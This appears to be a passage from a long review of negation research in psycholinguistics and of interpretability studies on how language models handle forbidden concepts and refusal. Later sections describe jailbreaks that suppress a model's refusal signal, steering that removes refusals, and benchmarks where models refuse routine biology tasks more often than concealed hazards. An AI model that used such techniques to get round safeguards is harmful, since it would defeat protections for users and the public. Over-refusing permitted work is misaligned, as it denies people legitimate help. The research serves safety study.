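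The procedure was similar to the eagle study's. Forty students in London read 28 test sentences mixed with others and saw a picture 250 milliseconds after each one. They had to say whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object.

| Sentence | Picture of the negated content (e.g. cooked spaghetti) | Picture of the actual state (e.g. raw spaghetti) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Jane didn't cook the spaghetti" | 992 ms | 1,054 ms |
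| "It was Jane who didn't cook the spaghetti" | 1,074 ms | 1,007 ms |

The plain sentences reproduced the earlier finding, and the cleft sentences reversed it. The difference between the two kinds of sentence was significant whether the researchers averaged by participant or by sentence. The reversal within the cleft sentences was significant only when they averaged by participant (p = 0.76 by sentence), so a handful of sentences may have produced most of it. The experiment is strong evidence that sentence structure changes what readers have in mind, but much weaker evidence that readers of a cleft sentence think of the actual state without first thinking of the denied one.

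A reviewer suggested that readers of the cleft sentences might have ignored "didn't", and that raw spaghetti might be easier to recognise. To check, Tian and colleagues gave affirmative versions of the sentences to 40 new participants, who responded faster to the cooked spaghetti after both plain and cleft sentences. The pictures of the actual state were therefore not easier in themselves, and readers of the negative cleft sentences did not respond like readers of affirmative ones.

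Tian and colleagues followed this up in 2016 by tracking people's eyes as they listened to similar sentences with both pictures in view. *Processing sentences with sentential and prefixal negation*, a 2020 study of brain responses, describes the result.

After plain negative sentences, people looked first at the picture of the negated content (the ironed shirt) and then at the picture of the actual state. After negative cleft sentences, they divided their attention between the two pictures instead of looking at the negated content first. This is a milder result than the reversal in 2010.

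### Brain responses to a negated word

Response times are measured after readers finish a sentence, while electrodes on the scalp can record brain activity as they read. Many studies of negation use the N400, a negative shift in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is harder to fit with what came before.

Fischler and colleagues (1983) recorded the N400 while people judged sentences about categories. "Tree" produced a larger N400 than "bird" after "A robin is a", and also after "A robin is not a", even though "A robin is not a tree" is true. The early response depended on whether the word was related to "robin", and "not" made no difference. This fits the two-step hypothesis well, because a reader who begins with "A robin is a tree" should have trouble with "tree" before applying the "not".

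Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, objected that hardly anyone would say "A robin is not a tree", because hardly anyone would think it was one. They compared denials that correct something a listener might believe, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", with uninformative ones, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". Students rated how natural the sentences were on a five-point scale, giving true denials of the first type an average of 3.90 and those of the second type 1.93.

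Nieuwland and Kuperberg then recorded brain responses from other students, 24 of whom provided usable data. In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, whether or not the sentence was negative. Readers had more trouble with "scuba-diving isn't very safe" than with "scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", so "isn't" had already affected how they processed the next few words. In the pointless denials, true and false words produced similar responses.

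This is strong evidence against the idea that readers must first go through a stage in which "not" has no effect on meaning. It doesn't show that readers never represented scuba-diving as dangerous. They could have done so while also taking account of "isn't", and they certainly needed the meaning of "dangerous" to tell that the word fitted the sentence. Nieuwland and Kuperberg also allow that people may process negation in two stages in some circumstances. "Robin" and "bird" are much more closely associated than "robin" and "tree", and that association may have hidden any early effect of "not" in the older experiment.

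*Event-related Potential Correlates of Negation in a Sentence–Picture Verification Paradigm* (Lüdtke, Friedrich and colleagues, 2008) reports signs of a delay in processing negation. Participants read sentences such as "In front of the tower there is no ghost" and then judged them against a picture of a tower with either a ghost or a lion in front. When the picture came after 250 milliseconds, the N400 was smaller for the ghost than for the lion, whether the sentence had affirmed or denied the ghost. Negation had a separate effect only later in the response. When the picture came after 1,500 milliseconds, negation and truth also affected the N400.

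The longer delay apparently gave people time to work the "no" into the meaning of the sentence. Lüdtke and colleagues point out that the sentence had just mentioned a ghost, and the mention alone could make a ghost easier to recognise. The smaller response to the ghost therefore does not show that people had pictured one.

In *Processing sentences with sentential and prefixal negation*, which appeared online in 2018, Dudschig and colleagues tested whether people only need more time before the critical word to take a negation into account. Their first experiment used sentences such as "Zebras are not stripy", with "thoughts" or "ladybirds" in place of "zebras" in other versions. The second moved the negation to the start, as in "It is not true that zebras are stripy", so that readers met it several words earlier. The extra time did not help, as the N400 in both experiments depended on whether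 "stripy" suited the noun, regardless of negation.

The result is a problem for any simple version of the idea that negation is merely slow to process. It is less of a problem for Nieuwland and Kuperberg, who could say that "Thoughts are not stripy" is as pointless as the sentence about the robin. An experiment by Ferguson and colleagues (2008) is harder for them to explain, because it gave the negation a context and a purpose. Participants read that if cats were not carnivores, families could feed them a bowl of carrots. "Carrots" produced a larger N400 than "fish", although only carrots made sense in the story. However, readers also had to set aside something they knew about cats, so "not" was only part of the difficulty.

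The 2020 study used longer sentences, like those in news reports. One described a biography of Obama as authorised, unauthorised or not authorised, and its details as correct or wrong. Mismatches in the affirmative sentences produced an N400 followed by a later positive response. Both kinds of negative sentence produced different patterns, which the researchers took as signs of greater difficulty. The results matched neither the two-step hypothesis nor the pragmatic account. The researchers suggest that each side may have been studying something different. Experiments that favour two steps tend to test fixed facts, such as whether a robin is a bird, while those that favour the pragmatic account test what is plausible in a situation.

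### Whether the negated content is suppressed or kept

Researchers also disagree about what happens to the negated content after the reader understands the denial. According to the suppression hypothesis, the reader discards it because it is no longer useful. According to the suppression/retention hypothesis, which Giora and colleagues developed, the reader discards or keeps it depending on the context and the speaker's goals.

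Early support for suppression came from tests of single words. As Kaup and Zwaan (2003) describe, people usually respond faster to the word "bread" than to "cookies" immediately after a sentence such as "Mary bakes bread but no cookies". This doesn't necessarily contradict the eagle result, because the eagle study compares two pictures of the denied object. The word test compares the denied object with one the sentence affirms, so cookies could be less available than bread and still be on the reader's mind.

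The drop in availability may not come from the negation itself. When people read that Elizabeth burns the letters but not the photographs, "photographs" does not become harder to access than "letters". In that story, the photographs survive and the letters do not. Kaup and Zwaan also tested colour words 1,500 milliseconds after a sentence. The words were less accessible if the colour was absent from the situation described, whether or not the sentence had explicitly negated it. By then, readers seemed to be keeping track of what was present in the situation.

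Hasson and Glucksberg (2006) used metaphors to test how people's understanding of a negated sentence changes over time. After reading "My lawyer is not a shark", people were quicker to recognise the word "vicious" at delays of 150 and 500 milliseconds, just as they were after the affirmative version. At 1,500 milliseconds they were no longer quicker to recognise "vicious". They were not quicker to recognise "gentle" either, except in a later analysis restricted to the metaphors that sounded least ironic. It therefore seems that people can stop representing the negated content without going on to represent the actual state.

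Whether a reader arrives at the actual state also depends on whether the denied word has an obvious opposite. Mayo and colleagues (2003) gave people descriptions such as "John is not a tidy person" and asked whether a particular behaviour fitted John. People were faster with behaviours that did fit, such as forgetting where he had left his keys. This result was clear for adjectives with an obvious opposite, such as "tidy" and "messy", but ambiguous for adjectives without one, such as "responsible".

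Other evidence suggests that people keep the denied concept in mind. Giora and colleagues (2004) found that "The instrument was not sharp" made people quicker to recognise "piercing", just as the affirmative sentence did. In a 2009 study, they showed people a picture of an open door with a cross over it and asked how well various captions explained it. "Don't leave the door open!" scored higher than "Close the door!", although the two ask for the same thing. To follow a warning, people need to remember what it forbids. A driver who took "no right turn" to mean "turn left" would be wrong, since going straight on is also allowed.

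He, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Processing of Visual Symbol Negation*, also used crossed-out pictures to test the order of the steps. Participants in China saw, for example, a picture of someone smoking with a red cross over it, and then judged whether a phrase agreed with it. They responded faster to "no smoking" than to "smoking" at delays of 250, 750 and 1,500 milliseconds. The researchers conclude that participants represented the actual state from the start, in one step, and cite earlier experiments on simple Chinese sentences with similar results. But the picture results have a simpler explanation. The phrase "no smoking" and the cross both express negation, so participants could match one to the other without imagining a smoke-free room.

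In the open-door study, Kaup and colleagues looked for active suppression and found none. If readers had inhibited the open door, they should have been slower to name it than to name an unrelated object. They were much faster, taking 634 milliseconds compared with 773 at the longer delay. This does not rule out suppression, because they had just read the word "door", which would have made it quicker to say.

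### Recent experiments on partial negation and attention

Most of the older experiments offered people two states to choose between, such as open and closed. Zuanazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, used adjectives that allow for degrees, such as "good" and "bad", and tracked how people's interpretations changed as they rated short phrases on a scale. People first treated a negated adjective such as "not good" much like "good", then moved towards "bad" without quite reaching it.

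The researchers also recorded magnetic fields from the brain and trained a classifier to tell the adjectives apart. It could still do so when the adjectives were negated, though less accurately. It did not mistake "not bad" for "good", as it should have if the brain had turned one into the other. Negation was therefore closer to weakening the representation of the denied word than to deleting or replacing it, at least for adjectives with a middle ground and over the fraction of a second that the recordings covered.

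In a 2026 conference talk, *Temporal Dynamics of Negated Spatial Cueing*, Maurer, Schöpper and Frings examined how negation affects attention rather than reading. People saw a cue such as "left" or "not right", then detected a target that could appear on the left, right, top or bottom. In two experiments, with 50 and 55 participants, "not right" sped up detection both on the left, where the cue pointed, and on the right, which it had ruled out. Maurer and colleagues interpreted this as support for a two-step process.

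Faster detection on both sides is good evidence that naming a location draws some attention there, even when the cue excludes it. The order of the steps is less certain, because the same result would occur if the word "right" made people attend to the whole horizontal axis without ever attending to the right alone.

### Why the white bear is a different case

The best-known experiment on unwanted thoughts tested how well people can suppress a thought, not how they understand a denial. Wegner and colleagues (1987) asked students to say whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if they thought of one. On average, they thought of it more than once a minute. When the students were then told to think of a white bear, they did so more often than other students who had been free to think of it from the beginning.

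Wegner later explained this with two processes. One is a deliberate search for something else to think about. The other is a background check for the forbidden thought, which requires some representation of a white bear to recognise one. When people are tired or busy, the search weakens but the check continues, so they keep thinking of the bear.

Wegner's students were trying to suppress a thought, but a person who reads "There was no white bear in the garden" is free to think about the bear or forget it. The students also reported conscious thoughts over several minutes, while the negation experiments measure differences of a few dozen milliseconds, which readers would not notice. Wegner's results therefore cannot show that a denial keeps its subject in mind for minutes, and the finding that readers think of a closed door within 1,500 milliseconds does not show that suppressing a thought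 is easy.

A listener told "Don't think of a white bear" has to understand the sentence before trying to obey it, and understanding it requires knowing what a white bear is.

### What the accounts agree on

Each of these accounts of negation requires the reader to represent what is being denied. In the propositional account, the reader represents the denied proposition and tags it as false. In the two-step hypothesis, the reader first simulates the situation being denied. Tian and colleagues have the reader use the denied words to work out which question the sentence addresses. Nieuwland and Kuperberg's readers could not have accepted "dangerous" so quickly without knowing what it meant. Even a reader who goes directly from "not open" to the idea of a closed door has to use the meaning of "open", because "not red" would produce a different idea.

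Researchers disagree about what a reader builds from a denial such as "The door is not open." Picturing an open door takes more than knowing what "open" means, and the two-step hypothesis is the only one in which readers routinely picture the open door first. The evidence for that first step is strongest when people read isolated sentences and are tested within about a quarter of a second. It is weakest for denials that answer a natural question or correct a likely mistake, which are the denials people mostly use. Experiments on people cannot settle whether language models treat denied or forbidden concepts in a similar way.

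Researchers also haven't settled how long people keep the negated content in mind. In the open-door and metaphor experiments, it had lost any advantage by 1,500 milliseconds, but the ratings of crossed-out pictures suggest that people hold on to it when it is the point of the message.

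## What a language model does with a concept it is told to avoid

Psychologists have to infer what a reader has in mind from small differences in speed, but researchers who study language models can read the hidden states directly. Since late 2025, several groups have run versions of the white bear experiment on language models. They instruct a model not to mention or think about something, then look for that thing in its hidden states. These experiments test whether a model can keep a concept out of its text without representing it. That is a more basic question than how refusal works, and none of the experiments involves a refusal that a model learned in training.

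### Mentioned, suppressed and absent concepts

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compared prompts that differ only in how they treat a concept. One prompt, "Describe an arctic environment", does not mention the white bear. A second version adds "Include white bear in the description", and a third adds "Do not mention white bear" to suppress the concept. The prompts covered 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, in 136 contexts.

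For each concept, they trained probes at every layer to distinguish texts that evoke it from similar texts that don't. A probe's score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the concept is easier to read from the hidden state. These are average scores for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, at the tokens associated with the concept:

| Layer | Absent | Suppressed | Mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
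| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

Suppressed concepts scored far above absent ones. They scored 0.01 above mentioned concepts at layer 4 and 0.02 to 0.07 below them from layer 8 onwards, so prohibiting a concept did not consistently make it more active than mentioning it did.

Most of the gap between suppressed and absent concepts is already present at layer 0, the first row, before the model has processed the prohibition. This suggests that most of it comes from the prompt's wording. Layer 0 is the hidden state before the model has combined a token with its neighbours, so "white bear" looks the same there after "Include" as after "Do not mention", and the probes give both a score of 0.802.

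Ramnauth and Scassellati addressed this with prompts that describe the concept without naming it, such as an instruction not to allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. They ran these prompts on three models and averaged the scores over all layers and tokens.

| Model | Absent | Described and prohibited | Mentioned by name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
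| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

The prohibited concept again fell between the other two, so the result does not depend on the literal words. But a model that understood the description would probably represent a white bear whatever the instruction. The experiment did not test a prompt that asked the model to include the large white mammal, which would have separated the effect of the description from that of the prohibition.

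The result also depends on which token the probe reads. At the last token, the suppressed concept was easiest to read in layers 1 to 4 and faded in deeper layers, while the mentioned concept stayed readable. In layer 3, the score was 0.667 for suppression and 0.366 for mention. This looks like a white bear effect, but the prompt wording could explain it, because "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept and "Include white bear in the description" doesn't.

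Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the forbidden concept leaks into the model's replies. When the model was told to avoid the concept, its replies were slightly closer in meaning to it than replies to prompts that left it out (0.284 against 0.275 on a similarity scale). Their control weakens this claim, because replies were closer still to the original concept (0.299) when they prohibited something unrelated, such as flowers.

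### "Think about" and "don't think about"

When an auditor examines the tokens of a refusal, the model may not be writing about the hazard. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created a similar situation in Anthropic's Claude models. Each model was told to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the hidden states on the sentence's tokens aligned with a direction for that word.

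Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but most still represented it above baseline when told not to. The gap usually emerged in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. In newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation had returned to baseline by the final layer, where the model produces its next token. Those models could therefore represent the word with almost no effect on what they wrote.

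The same gap appeared in 14 open models from three families, with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. After "don't think about", activity in those models was near baseline and often slightly above it. The gap did not clearly depend on size, so it may come from a simple mechanism, such as marking a word as worth attention, rather than anything like human self-control.

Lindsey also compared "I often think about aquariums" with "I don't often think about aquariums", which differ by a negation but don't instruct the model to think or not think about anything. The difference in activity was much smaller or absent. The drop in activity therefore seems to depend on what the model is told to do, and grammatical negation alone contributes little.

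Anthropic researchers extended the experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They used a tool that lists the words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text, and checked whether the concept reached the top of that list while the model copied an unrelated sentence. It almost never did if the prompt didn't mention the concept. In the two simpler tasks, which involved holding a concept or a sum in mind, the concept reached the top on most trials when the prompt merely mentioned it, and about as often when the prompt said "do not think about" it. Describing the concept as irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below that of a bare mention in every model.

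In a test with 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" also ranked near the top of the list on 93% of the "don't think" trials and none of the "think about" trials, although the model copied every sentence perfectly. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought, but the instruction alone might bring up these words. An auditor who saw only the list could wrongly suspect a problem with the reply.

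### When the forbidden word gets out

A concept can be active without affecting the reply, so it is a separate question whether a prohibition makes the forbidden word more likely to appear. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability *p* that the next word would be "sheep". Their rebound score, in bits, is

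rebound = log₂ *p* − (average log₂ *p* after the longest fillers)

A score of 3 means that "sheep" is about eight times as likely as after the longest fillers. Most of the models showed clear rebound soon after the instruction, and it was strongest when the filler was about a related subject. The exception, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

The choice of baseline makes this weaker evidence than it seems. A word the model has just read tends to be more likely than one it read a thousand tokens ago, so "Do mention sheep" might produce a similar score. The score must also approach zero as the filler gets longer, because the longest fillers are the baseline. But rebound fell quickly, halving within the shortest quarter of filler lengths in eight of the nine models.

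To find which parts of Llama-3-8B-Instruct produce the effect, Mann and colleagues also switched off its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. About 27% of the model's more than 1,000 heads made the word more likely, 30% made it less likely and the rest had very little effect. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17.

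In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), Rana measured a word's probability with and without an instruction not to use it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, answered 2,500 prompts that each called for one word, such as the capital of France. When told not to use the expected word, it still did so on 624 of them. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures and in 13% of the successes. Forbidding a word by name can therefore make a model more likely to use it, but most failures had another cause. In 40% of them the instruction lowered the probability by more than 0.1, though not enough to keep the model from using the word, and in the remaining third it made little difference.

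A better guide to failure was how likely the model had been to use the word in the first place. If *P*₀ is the word's probability without the prohibition, the curve that Rana fitted is

chance of using the forbidden word = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀))

This gives 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use, although individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

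Successes and failures diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, pushed towards the expected answer, and attention eventually pushed against it. Rana measured these pushes in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For strongly expected answers, the feed-forward push in the final layer was 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention pushed back by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Rana also took hidden states from the run without the prohibition and substituted them into the run with it. In failures, doing this in the late layers lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, which is causal evidence that the prohibition had made the word more available.

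Rana also tested a more intuitive explanation, that the model fails when it attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The model did so in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures.

### Using a concept in order to avoid it

Most of these results are compatible with the forbidden concept being left over from the prompt and not helping the model avoid it. One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the concept does help. The researchers wrote 63 sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude to name either the country described or a country the sentence doesn't describe. Then they removed the direction for "France" from the hidden states, either in an early band of layers (38% to 54% of the way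 through the model) or in a late one (75% to 92%).

Removing the France direction late made Claude less likely to say "France", both when asked to name it and when told to avoid it. Removing the direction early left Claude able to name France when asked, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when told not to. Removing the direction for another country had a smaller effect.

This is the best evidence that a model uses the concept it avoids, because it comes from an intervention. The word "France" was not in the prompt, so reading it did not cause the activity. However, the tasks were very simple, and Claude had to work out which country to exclude, while a dangerous request usually states its subject.

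Ordinary negation seems to use the negated word too. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *How Language Models Process Negation*) studied how Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could start from animals in general and suppress the amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly favours words like "mammal". They found evidence of both, but the second mechanism was more important. In it, attention first carries information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers then passes the combined representation to the position where the model answers.

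Late attention heads work against this by promoting associated words such as "frog". Across six models, accuracy was 92–97% on affirmative sentences but 45–58% on negative ones. Switching off attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negative sentences to 64–69%.

The model does not first complete the sentence as if "not" were missing, so the way it builds the negated meaning seems closer to the one-step accounts of human negation than to the two-step hypothesis, although it still has to start from "amphibian".

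### How far the comparison with refusal holds

Refusing a request about a pathogen resembles denying a sentence about an amphibian in that both act on specific content. The France experiment shows that removing a model's representation of such content can make the model fail to avoid it. A model that lost its representation of pathogens might likewise answer requests it now refuses, though none of these experiments tested that.

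However, a refusal is a choice about a request, not the negation of a proposition. Unlike "The door is not open", which is true or false, "I can't help with that" denies nothing about the pathogen. "Do not mention sheep" is a closer parallel because it concerns what the model should do, but that prohibition is in the prompt. In the pathogen case, the user asks for the forbidden content, and the tendency to withhold it comes from training. Lindsey's results are another reason for caution, because a negative sentence affected hidden states much less than an instruction did.

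The user has also already named the pathogen, so its features would probably be active whether the model refused, complied or misunderstood the question. The auditor's finding is therefore even less surprising than the comparison with negation suggests, and it can't show that the model uses the hazard topic to decide whether to refuse, which only steering could test.

The timing of the human experiments is the hardest part to apply to language models, but some research supports treating a model's layers as stages in time. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) uses measures taken across layers to predict how people process information. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), early layers best matched quick measures, such as how long readers look at a word, while later layers best matched a slower task in which people choose between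 two possible continuations.

The match is loose, though. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, found that people read a word more slowly when a model's prediction settles in later layers, even if the word is no less likely in the final prediction. Across eight pooled collections of reading data, including this depth improved predictions of reading time about a third as much as including a standard measure of the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for differences between the collections, the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

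Even with a perfect match, an auditor would not know how long hazard activity should last. A model runs through all its layers for every token it writes, so a 50-token refusal from a 32-layer model involves 1,600 layer computations. Readers stopped picturing the open door within 1,500 milliseconds, but the human data don't show whether that corresponds to a few layers or to several tokens.

An auditor should therefore expect some hazard activity during a refusal and should not treat it as a fault in itself. The experiments do not show that this activity must last through the whole reply. In Llama, the suppressed concept faded in deeper layers at the last token, and avoiding "France" depended on an early band of layers. A model also does not need to carry the pathogen forward in the hidden states of its own reply, because attention gives it access to the user's request at every token. Once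 it has written "I can't help", it may need little else to finish the sentence. An average of hazard activity over the reply's tokens, such as the one DeLeeuw's audit uses, could therefore be low even if the model fully represented the hazard while reading the request.

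## Separating recognition of harm from the decision to refuse

A model can refuse every request without representing danger, but to refuse only some, it must carry some difference between those and the rest from the prompt through to the reply. Refusal rates alone are enough to calculate how large that difference must be.

### What selective refusal requires

Suppose a model refuses 91% of hazardous prompts and 30% of benign ones, as Llama 3.2 1B did in DeLeeuw's tests. Just before each reply, an auditor records the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer. Hazardous prompts produce one distribution of these recordings, *P*, and benign prompts produce another, *Q*.

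Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For any set *A* of possible states, the auditor can compare the share of hazardous prompts whose state falls in *A* with the share of benign prompts whose state does. The distance is the largest gap that any choice of *A* can produce:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no state occurs in both. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the maximum accuracy in guessing a prompt's kind from its state is (1 + TV)/2.

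The later layers have only this state to work with, so any two prompts that produce the same state *h* have the same chance of a refusal. Call that chance *g*(*h*), and let *p*(*h*) and *q*(*h*) be how often the state occurs among hazardous and benign prompts. Each refusal rate is an average of *g*, so the gap between them is

0.91 − 0.30 = Σ *g*(*h*) × [*p*(*h*) − *q*(*h*)]

Since *g* is a probability, the sum is largest when *g* is 1 for every state that is more common among hazardous prompts and 0 for all others. The sum then adds up *p* − *q* over the states where *p* is larger, which gives the total variation distance. The sum can't exceed this distance for any model, so the distance must be at least 0.61, and the best guesser would be right at least 80% of the time.

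The same argument works at every layer, but strictly it covers only the first token of the reply. Later tokens can also depend on the prompt's hidden states at lower layers, so the full state has to include those layers for the argument to cover a whole reply. DeLeeuw's tiers were small (22 and 23 prompts), so as an estimate for similar prompts, the figure is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

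The bound gives a minimum size for the difference but doesn't identify what differs. A single yes-or-no flag that was on for 91% of hazardous prompts and 30% of benign ones would satisfy it, even if the flag only responded to the word "pathogen". A full hidden state records so much about a prompt's wording that the states for two sets of different prompts will nearly always differ by much more than 0.61, even in a model that never refuses. The bound is more informative about the part of the state that the refusal depends on, because that part must also differ by at least 0.61.

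Selective refusal requires the difference only when the model starts to refuse, so pathogen features need not stay active throughout the reply, where DeLeeuw's audit looks for them.

### When refusals follow wording

Wording can lead a system to refuse the wrong requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the LatchBio benchmark, which pairs routine biology tasks with tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task sounds alarming because it mentions a cobra toxin, but it asks for small proteins that bind to the toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. One concealed-hazard task asks for help producing a protein that is a toxin, but the task doesn't use that word and describes the protein only in an attached file.

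Nearly every combination of model and software refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The bound still applies to these systems because they refused the two kinds of task at different rates. A system that refused 74% of routine tasks and 62% of hazardous ones, the highest rates in the benchmark, would need an internal difference of at least 0.12, but that difference would not be a recognition of danger.

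The two refusal rates also rose together across the 16 combinations, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both kinds of refusal have a single trigger, the surface text. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because safeguards that analysed the biology carefully but differed in strictness would produce it too. The higher refusal rates on routine tasks are better evidence, since strictness alone can't explain them.

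Most of these refusals came from separate filters that providers run, which can block a request before the model works on it. For GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. An auditor could not learn anything about a filter's refusal by examining the model's hidden states. When asked to assess the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%, though the filters left few runs to judge by.

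*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested how much wording affects refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters and no separate filter. Adding one alarming but irrelevant word to a request raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test on benign prompts that a model had refused, replacing one word with a harmless-sounding synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a neutral word changed it by at most 2 points.

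The synonym result is more convincing because a synonym preserves the meaning of the request, while an added word may change what the user seems to want. When Zhang and colleagues added alarming words to benign prompts, the model treated the word as part of the request in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. A person might also hesitate over a cake order that ended in the word "bomb".

Replacing words in harmful prompts with suitable synonyms lowered refusal rates by 8 to 23 points. About a quarter of those prompts had no synonym that kept the meaning without suggesting harm. Wording and danger are therefore hard to separate completely, since the word that names a hazard is often the best evidence of it.

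Zhang and colleagues also followed the effect through the layers of Qwen3.5-4B. At the alarming word's token, 70% to 88% of the change in the hidden state was specific to that word, and the change barely predicted whether the model would refuse. At the end of the prompt, different alarming words shifted the hidden state in much the same direction, and the size of the shift predicted refusal. Across the eight models, steering against this direction removed 41% to 92% of the extra refusals caused by an added word. The model seems to represent the particular word first and convert it into a general shift towards refusal later.

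Other evidence suggests that models also represent something about harm beyond a prompt's wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested probes on harmful and benign prompts with closely matched wording. A probe given only surface features had an AUROC, the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A probe on the hidden states of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention, could separate the two groups.

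A model can carry information about whether a request is harmful even if it was never trained to refuse or no longer refuses. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including base models with no chat training and models deliberately modified to stop refusing.

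### A harm direction and a refusal direction

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, tries to distinguish the harm judgement from the refusal signal directly. In chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, the researchers compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because refusals depended heavily on the closing markers.

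Because harm and refusal usually occur together, Zhao and colleagues looked for requests where the model had made a mistake, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. They located the centre of the harmful requests that the model refused and the centre of the harmless ones that it answered, then checked which centre the mistakes were closer to.

| Request | Closer match at the end of the instruction | Closer match at the end of the prompt |
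| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

At the end of the instruction, the model's hidden states clustered by how harmful the request was, whether or not the model went on to refuse, but by the end of the prompt they clustered by whether it would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the model might instead have changed its assessment between the two tokens and refused the harmless request because it had come to treat the request as harmful. To test this, they needed to change each signal separately. They calculated a harmfulness direction by subtracting averages, as for the refusal direction, but at the last token of the instruction. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

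Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not use refusal rates to distinguish the two. They therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite answers. They told the model what a user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No", which sounds like a refusal, if it could not.

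| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

The cake example is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than push the model towards refusing, because adding it moved the answer away from "No". The bomb example is just as informative about the refusal direction, because adding that direction led the model to answer that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. This answer makes little sense as a judgement but is easy to explain as a push towards words like "No".

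For the same reason, the cake example is weak evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement. The model still answered "No", but a push towards "No" would have produced that answer even if the model had begun to represent cakes as dangerous.

The steering result also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test on newer models and found that the harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The harm direction reversed none in a stricter Llama test that compared it with random directions of the same size. The causal evidence for a separate harm direction is therefore stronger for Qwen than for recent Llama models.

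Zhao and colleagues found the same split in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Successful jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong, so the model answered requests it still represented as harmful. The same happened when later training made a model accept harmful instructions, because that training had little effect on the harm signal.

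A safeguard called Latent Guard uses this to classify a request by which group its hidden state resembles at the end of the instruction. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was right 75% of the time. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, was right 17.8% of the time. The comparison suggests that Qwen2 had useful information about harm that didn't lead it to refuse. It doesn't show that Qwen2 understood why the requests were harmful, since a classifier needs only a pattern that separates the two groups.

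### Where the two signals come apart

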